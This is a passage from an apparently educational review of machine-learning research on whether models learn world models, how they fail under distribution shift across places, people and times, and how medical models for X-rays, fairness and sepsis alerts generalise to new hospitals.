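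| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data were about 40 steps long. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of that length has about a 33% chance of at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). About a third of the first model's routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most routes fail.

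The random-walk model coped far better, even though the strange map came from its routes, so an incoherent map doesn't always cause failures in practice. The most likely reason is that random walks show which turns are legal at intersections that no sensible route would pass through. The amount of data explains less, because the traffic model was trained on ten times as many routes as the first model and did no better.

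### Orbits without gravity

Newton's law of gravity explains the orbits of planets, but it also applies beyond them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained on orbits uses the physics behind them when learning something new. A few examples always fit many rules, and the rules that a learning method tends to pick are its inductive bias. The paper's "inductive bias probe" retrains a model on many small tasks whose answers depend on the true hidden state, then compares its extrapolations with those of a reference model that receives that state directly.

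Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then retrained the model 100 times, each time on 100 examples of a different quantity calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that relied on Newtonian mechanics would have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The retrained models often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different states.

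A more direct test used the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team retrained the model to predict this force in a collection of 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance at all, so a planet would feel the same pull however far it was from its sun. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The reference model's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

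These formulas may not be what the network computes, because the software always returns its best fit, even to predictions that follow no simple rule. The evidence is that the predictions followed no consistent law, although the reference model showed that the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, labeled only "Outcome", and had to fill in the remaining outcomes. The masses are fixed within a system, so the force times the squared distance from the sun is constant. In the example prompt, the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has a squared distance of 728.3 and an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so the constant is 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66),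 the squared distance is 656.5, so the answer should be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, though their training text certainly included Newton's law. But the prompt never mentioned force, so the models may have failed because they didn't recognise the quantity as force, rather than because they hadn't learned the law. All three models are also outdated, and five solar systems are a small sample.

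### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbit model's failure to the way its data were encoded. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The model therefore started with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Even after training, the best simple readout of position from the symbols' vectors accounted for only 86% of the variation, and a network that represents distance badly can't use it to calculate a force.

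Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse (accounting for 99.8% of the variation) better than the force (about 90%). With only two, the probe could read the force better than the ellipse, accounting for 99.9% of the variation in force.

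The first model resembles Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions because its method was less sensitive to noise. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favored the model that represented forces less well. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, though, so a model without Newton's law may still have learned something true. The experiment was also easier than the original, with one planet at a time and a sun of the same strength in every system.

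### Board states in Othello

The best evidence that models can form accurate internal maps comes from Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it the rules or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network. The error rate was still 0.02%.

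A probe could read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. But this probe was itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe computed the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this objection. A much simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums, was up to 99.6% accurate when it classified discs as "mine" or "yours", but only about 75% accurate when it classified them as black or white.

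The network might not use the board that the probe reads from it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the board representation affects the predicted moves, since the network can't have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

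The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found similar internal layouts. When the models were trained on all the data, fewer than 0.1% of their next moves were illegal, but their error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves at a time.

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games treated the same board alike 98% of the time when different moves led to it, and 97% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced one move in ten. The other, trained on championship games, scored 0% and 5%. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games rarely show which moves are legal after one, much as shortest routes leave out most of a city. The championship dataset was also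 more than 100 times smaller, which may also explain some of the difference.

Even training on random games does not guarantee that a model will use the whole board on a new task. When Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe from their orbit study to Othello models, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. Models retrained to output the board often got it wrong but still produced one with the right legal moves. The team concludes that such models often recover just enough of the board to predict legal moves. Pre-training on the game still helped with other questions about the board. A model of the same type as a language model learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without pre-training.

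Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on lists of chess moves, and those trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. They then had the models play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program provoked an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it did so in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

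They also found that the board state a probe could read had little effect on the moves of most of these models, which seems to contradict the Othello experiments. This may be partly because the researchers studied different layers. The chess probes read only the network's last layer, when it may already have finished using the board state, while Li and colleagues altered the network from the middle layers onwards.

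### When a network should recover hidden variables

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives some theoretical guidance on when to expect a world model. It treats the hidden state as a list z of d bits, and the data x as a scrambled version of it, x = ψ(z). A model cannot identify z from the data alone, because different hidden variables, scrambled differently, could produce the same data. But a preference for simple functions, which neural networks often have, can resolve this ambiguity.

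To measure simplicity, they write each bit as +1 or −1, so that every function becomes a sum of products of bits. A function's degree is the largest number of bits in any of these products. For example, the function that outputs whether two bits differ has degree 2.

A network can solve a task directly from the data, or it can first recover the hidden bits and work from those. For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex, so a preference for simplicity does not favour recovering the bits. With several tasks, the network can recover them once and reuse them. If sᵢ is the amount by which this lowers the degree of task i, then

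total degree of direct solutions − total degree using hidden bits ≥ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − d²

Recovering d hidden bits adds at most d² to the total degree, or 9 for three bits. If recovering them lowers the degree of each task by 2, four tasks lower the total by 8, which is not enough to guarantee an advantage. Five tasks lower it by 10, so the shared representation is simpler overall. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the tasks, the simplest solution does recover the true hidden variables.

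The proof assumes that training finds the simplest solution, but real networks only tend towards it, and the result depends on the network's design. The result fits the Othello evidence fairly well. Predicting the legal moves in random games is like answering 60 questions about the same board, one for each square where a player can move. A model that only has to continue orbits has less need to represent masses and forces.

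In *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) call the evidence for world models "at best mixed". Mullainathan and Rambachan also worked on the taxi and orbit studies. Their assessment seems fair, but it does not mean that models cannot reason. Models of late 2026 prove theorems that had been open for decades. Readers can check a proof line by line without knowing what the model represents internally. But when streets have just closed, a taxi driver has to trust the model's route before anyone has driven it, and a high score on ordinary routes does not show whether the model has the map it would need.

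## Benchmarks that move models to new places, people and times

The taxi models made mistakes when researchers forced them off their usual routes. A shift benchmark tests for the same weakness with real-world data. Its makers group the examples by the place, time or person they came from, train a model on some of the hospitals, countries, years or users, and test it on the others.

A poor score on the new data doesn't prove that the change in data caused it, because the new data may be harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, discuss software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads hard to pick out whatever pictures a model learned from. The researchers therefore compared two models on wheat from the same countries. A model trained only on other countries scored 49.6%, and one whose training pictures included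 the test countries scored 63.3%. Moving to new countries lowered the score by 13.7 points, a figure that doesn't depend on how easy the wheat was in the training countries.

### Satellite images and product reviews

WILDS brought together ten datasets with shifts of this kind. One contains about half a million satellite images, which a model must sort into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. A model's score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst in. A standard network scored 32.3%, and one that had also trained on recent images scored 48.6%, so the shift in time lowered the score by 16.3 points. Even the better network got more than half of its answers wrong in its worst region, so the shift in time can't be the only cause of error. The dataset also has far fewer images from Africa than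 from the Americas.

Another dataset tests how well a model can guess the star rating of an Amazon review from its text when the reviewer is not in the training set. The model was right 71.9% of the time on average, but 53.8% of the time or less for one reviewer in ten. This gap of 18.1 points shows that the model serves people unevenly, but not that the shift to new reviewers is the cause. There was too little data to check this by training a model on each reviewer's own writing. Some people's ratings may be hard for anyone to guess. For example, one reviewer complained that the colour of some shoes faded very quickly but gave them five stars.

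Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which performance fell a lot. They also list real shifts that made little difference, such as recognising objects seen from cars in new locations and judging the tone of Yelp reviews by new users. The benchmark therefore shows how much a shift can hurt performance, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Special training methods rarely helped. One of them, which lowers the loss of the worst-performing group, had earlier improved the bird and celebrity classifiers. On a test of toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. That group was already in the training data, so the method could give it more weight. On the satellite images, it scored 30.8%, slightly worse than standard training, probably because reweighting old images can't show a model what people built later.

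### Objects in other people's homes

ImageNet tends to show objects on typical backgrounds and from a few familiar angles. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomized each object's rotation, background and camera angle. The dataset has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which ImageNet also covers. For those 113 kinds, networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. Accuracy on both sets improved across networks released between 2012 and 2018, but a large gap remained.

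When Barbu and colleagues trained networks further on ObjectNet's own pictures, accuracy rose only slightly. They attribute this to the random angles and backgrounds, which leave few easy patterns to exploit, but the photographs may also simply be harder. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet mostly shows single objects close up, so networks trained on it may be failing at cluttered scenes rather than unusual angles, though Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as largely centred and unobstructed. In an earlier reanalysis, Borji found problems with the labels, but accounting for them still left a substantial drop in accuracy.

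*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services and one system trained on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's income. Annotators checked whether any of a system's top five guesses was right. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems labelled the soap in one Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, most labels were bathroom fixtures, and one system output "soap dispenser".

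DeVries and colleagues suggest two main causes. ImageNet and two other popular datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The datasets' makers also searched the web mostly in English, and a search for "wedding" in English brings up very different pictures from the same search in Hindi.

The Dollar Street result is evidence of brittleness, since the systems did worse on homes unlike those in their training pictures. It is also evidence of social bias, because the errors vary with income and country, and nothing about recognising soap justifies serving poor families worse. As with the invented bank, the usual test data contained too few of the affected people to reveal the errors. The ObjectNet result is evidence only of brittleness, because a chair lying on its side is equally hard to recognise whoever owns it.

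However, part of the income gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels a few kinds of object by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool, and *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) mentions a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has recognised the object but may still be marked wrong. To test networks limited to ImageNet's categories, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) had to match Dollar Street's labels to ImageNet's, pairing "toys" with "toyshop" and "salt" with "salt shaker", even though some families keep their salt in a bag. Such mismatches make the gap a less reliable measure of what systems can recognise, though they also result from building categories around richer homes.

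### Accuracy on the line

Models that score higher on ordinary tests usually perform better elsewhere too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, each on a test set like its training data and on a shifted one. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a line. On the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as deep networks. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of a dataset moved models along the same line.

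The line is straight only after a rescaling, which replaces each accuracy with a value z, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of cases lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For a simplified problem with two classes of bell-shaped data, Miller and colleagues proved that

z(accuracy under shift) ≈ k × z(ordinary accuracy)

Here, k is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the two classes, divided by the factor by which it changes the spread within them. If the shift brings the classes 30% closer together and doesn't change the spread, k is 0.7. The proof assumes that the shift also moves the data in a random direction that is independent of the models, so none of them has an advantage.

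We can use the line to separate robustness from general skill. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts. The table shows the paper's example of two models and adds predictions from a line with k = 0.7.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
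| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under shift that the line predicts | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Actual accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +2.8 points | −5.5 points |

Model B is slightly better on the shifted data, so a user choosing between the two should pick it. But it does worse on that data than expected from its ordinary score, while Model A does better than expected.

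Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models this way, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. On a test using video frames, some networks trained to resist deliberate tampering gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy on the shifted frames fell by 8.5 points because their ordinary accuracy had dropped so much. Training on larger and more varied data was the only technique that helped on several shifts, and the gains were small. On re-collected or differently collected test sets, the best of the accurate models were 1 to 2 points above the line, but a network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

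The linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift does not always hold. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under shift.

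### What captioned web pictures changed

CLIP scored much further above the line. It can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet, by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases that name each category. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compared its accuracy on ImageNet with its average accuracy on seven naturally shifted test sets. The gap was up to 75% smaller than for standard networks. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places CLIP well above the line on an average of five shifts, including ObjectNet.

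CLIP differed from earlier networks in the amount of data, the use of captions and the training method, among other things. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied these three separately and ruled out each as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Changing where the training pictures came from affected robustness substantially. This fits the mathematical model, in which a network can rise above the line only if its training data contain information about the direction of the shift. It also explains why training on 300 million pictures could fail to improve robustness even though training on a more varied collection improved it.

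Those gains were mostly limited to natural photographs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard networks on the other kinds of shift it tested. Training a broad model further on one narrow dataset can also undo the gains. Miller and colleagues cite work in which this raised accuracy but lowered effective robustness.

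### Language models and real users

Language models learn from even broader data, but companies often fine-tune them on requests from their existing users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests what happens when the requests change. Its framework, LENS, uses English-language prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its 192 splits separate training prompts from test prompts by period, type of user or place. For example, one split has training prompts from Tokyo and test prompts from California.

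Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and their original replies, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test setting. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts per split. They also measured how similar the training and test prompts were, on a scale where random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

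| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the share of contests lost across all the splits, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose nearly every contest. The disadvantage across time periods was modest.

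The result for types of user is odd, because losses were twice as frequent as in the comparisons over time, even though the prompts differed less. One reason may be that both models in the comparisons over time could draw on the same early months. Another may be that similar prompts recurred within a group. Users were grouped by when they started using the service and how often they used it, and frequent users tended to send many versions of one template. A model fine-tuned on the same group could have seen a template together with a good answer, so its advantage would come more from that exposure than from understanding those users better.

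Doubling the model's size didn't reduce the losses. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of its contests across types of user, and the 7-billion one lost 88%. But each competed against a model of its own size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the larger one gave better answers overall. The results apply most directly to small models fine-tuned for a narrow set of users. Developers of general chatbots would not normally fine-tune them on prompts from one city.

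### New numbers in old problems

Some tests change much less. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, replaced the numbers in school word problems with other small numbers, kept the solution steps the same and used a program to work out the new answers. They tested three open models, DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), without letting them use code.

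Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps. It mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular. So these models can handle new numbers in simple problems, but they are less reliable when a solution has several steps.

The GSM8K drop may overstate the effect of changing the numbers, because Barker and colleagues changed only problems that a model had first solved correctly. If a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, its accuracy on the problems it got right will fall from 100% to 90% when it tries them again, even with the same numbers. Some of the automatic rewrites may also be faulty, although the team kept only those it had high confidence in.

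### Robots that reach for missing objects

Robots face kinds of shift that don't occur in text or photographs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models in simulation, on tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Under the usual conditions, which closely resemble the training data, the models succeeded 64% to 98.5% of the time. Changes made before a task began, such as moving an object or camera, lowered success rates by 25 to 42 percentage points. Changes made while the robot was working lowered them by 17 to 33 points, with an average of 26.5.

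Some high-scoring models went through the same grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object. Others moved towards where it usually stood during training. Rewording the instruction seemed to matter less, lowering the scores of 15 of the 17 models by less than 5 points. However, some models also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless, so rewording may have little effect because these models hardly use the instruction.

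More data quickly fixed part of the problem. The researchers gave one model ten demonstrations on each of eight training tasks under five kinds of change. Its success rate on other tasks under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the gain came from trials with obstacles in the robot's path, where the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a shifted camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. This remedy also requires knowing in advance which changes to demonstrate.

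### Can a corpus cover everything?

Developers might reply that shift benchmarks mattered when datasets were small, but that a corpus holding most of what people have written and photographed will cover almost anything a user sends. Miller and colleagues partly agree, noting that pre-training makes it less clear what counts as "in distribution". CLIP may do well on odd photographs because its training data already included similar ones.

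Scale can narrow the gap in two ways. Broader data can lift a model above the line, as with CLIP. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), such results show that human-level robustness to shifts is possible with enough data. Higher ordinary accuracy also narrows the gap for models on the line. With k = 0.7, the gap is 8.5 points at 90% accuracy and 1.4 points at 99.9%. Scale has brought large gains on natural photographs, and models with at least 31 billion parameters have almost no gap on short arithmetic problems. Gaps remained in 2026 for problems with several steps and for robots. Neither the LENS study nor the arithmetic test included the strongest closed models, which may well do better.

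The claim that nothing lies outside a broad corpus is also hard to test. If people count an input as covered whenever a model handles it well, the claim can't be wrong. Even if a corpus did contain every kind of input, a model could still do badly on the rare ones, because they count for little in its average error. A corpus also can't include anything that happens after it was collected.

Combinations of changes are a further difficulty. The robot benchmark's 42 kinds of change make 861 possible pairs and 11,480 possible sets of three. One robot model succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. This result may exaggerate the problem, because the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks impossible. All five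 models tested on this pair succeeded close to one time in eight.

Large corpora create a different problem if they contain the test itself. Barbu and colleagues note that researchers had found pictures from a popular bird dataset in ImageNet. To let anyone search a training set for copies of ObjectNet pictures, Barbu and colleagues gave each one a red border one pixel wide and asked users to remove the border just before testing. Leaked items usually make a model look more robust than it is. But if only the ordinary test leaks, the model's score on that test is inflated and the drop under shift looks too large.

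Changing the numbers in a problem is one defence against leakage, because a memorised answer no longer helps. Some of the drop on GSM8K could therefore come from models no longer benefiting from memorised answers to the original questions. But leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the questions in MAWPS and MultiArith have been public for longer and accuracy on those hardly fell.

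## Hospital models for X-rays, sepsis and extra care

Medical models face the same changes of place and population as the models in shift benchmarks, but their mistakes can delay treatment. A hospital model can fail because it relies on a shortcut, because its patients differ from those in its training data, or because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. These faults need different remedies but can look alike to someone who sees only the model's outputs.

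### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana only for testing. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

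| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 is strange because the same model scored no more than 0.805 at either hospital alone. It was possible because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Suppose we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection. In 73% of such pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a rule that scores Mount Sinai patients higher ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, even though it ignores the lungs. Zech and colleagues got 0.861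 when they tried such a rule on their test images.

The team trained a network to identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it made 14 mistakes on 30,450 test images. It picked up the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner to mark left and right, but cropping those out would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

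To see whether the pneumonia models used this information, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
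| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on X-rays from its training hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers set the difference in pneumonia rates themselves. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but in all four unbalanced sets the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is too large to be due to chance.

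Geirhos and colleagues described this detector as having largely learned to identify the hospital, which slightly overstates it. The model trained on data from both hospitals did much better than chance within each one, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. It also had the highest score of the three models in Indiana. Combining the data made the model's overall score at the two training hospitals misleading, but there is no sign that it made the model worse for new patients.

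Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's system stored one set of images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

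Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well overall and still miss patients in the emergency department who have no tube yet. This failure would show up in a test on untreated patients but not in a test at another hospital.

### Recognising the patient's race

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Their AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

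The team then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. Networks usually did about as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. They even succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, a network trained on data with diseases equally distributed had an AUC of 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. The team never identified the features responsible.

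This seems to depend on the type of image. For heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well between institutions. It attributes the predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. But in *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

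Gichoya and colleagues state that they did not establish a new disparity in care. A network that can learn to identify race when trained to do so may not use race when its task is to find disease. But their work rules out the assumption that a model can't treat patients differently by race if its only input is the scan.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between what networks encode about patients and how unequally the networks perform across patient groups. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the patient groups, the training method and the settings. For each network, they measured how well its learned representation revealed a patient's age, sex or race. They also measured the error gap, here the difference between two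 groups in the share of sick patients the network missed.

Every task showed gaps between groups, reaching 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded more about the group usually had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of disease and group that the researchers highlight. These correlations don't prove that the encoding caused the errors.

Within the Boston data, the problem looked solvable. Networks trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between patients over 80 and those under 40. Methods that gave more weight to the worse-served group, or penalised the network for encoding age, could close the gap with almost no loss in AUC. For some tasks, however, the fairer networks had lower precision, and their scores matched the real risk less consistently across groups.

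The team tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, as in most of the shift benchmarks. Fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere.

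A fair model can become unfair without changing. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients on blurry portable X-rays and 10% on sharp X-rays from a fixed machine, and these rates are the same for men and women.

| | Women with portable X-rays | Men with portable X-rays | Sick women missed | Sick men missed | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
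| Second hospital | 80% | 20% | 26% | 14% | 12 points |

At the first hospital, women's miss rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, and men's is the same. At the second, more women are too ill to walk to the fixed machine, so theirs becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. The equal rates at the first hospital depended on the mix of patients there as well as on the model. In general,

new gap = old gap + (rise in women's miss rate − rise in men's miss rate)

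so a gap of zero survives a move only if the move affects both groups equally. Yang and colleagues give a real case, a network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which accounts for nearly all of the resulting gap of 3.2 points.

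A correction can also fit one hospital too closely. If engineers lower the alarm threshold for women because the local machines produce less clear X-rays of them, the lower threshold will create a new imbalance at any hospital with better machines.

Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and group, choosing the network whose representation revealed least about the group led, on average, to a smaller gap between groups than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original dataset. The training method that worked best on outside data was one that penalises encoding the group. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that anyone could remove race from medical images. The two findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues changed the representation rather than the image, and a partial reduction was enough to help. The evidence on race is thinner than that on age and sex,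 since only one of the five outside datasets recorded race. Removing information about the group would not always be right, because it can be medically relevant, as sex is to the risk of breast cancer.

Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test medical AI models at outside hospitals. A hospital that buys a model may therefore have to rely on the developer's claim that it is fair, based on patients who could be quite unlike the hospital's own.

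### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone independent had evaluated it.

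*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
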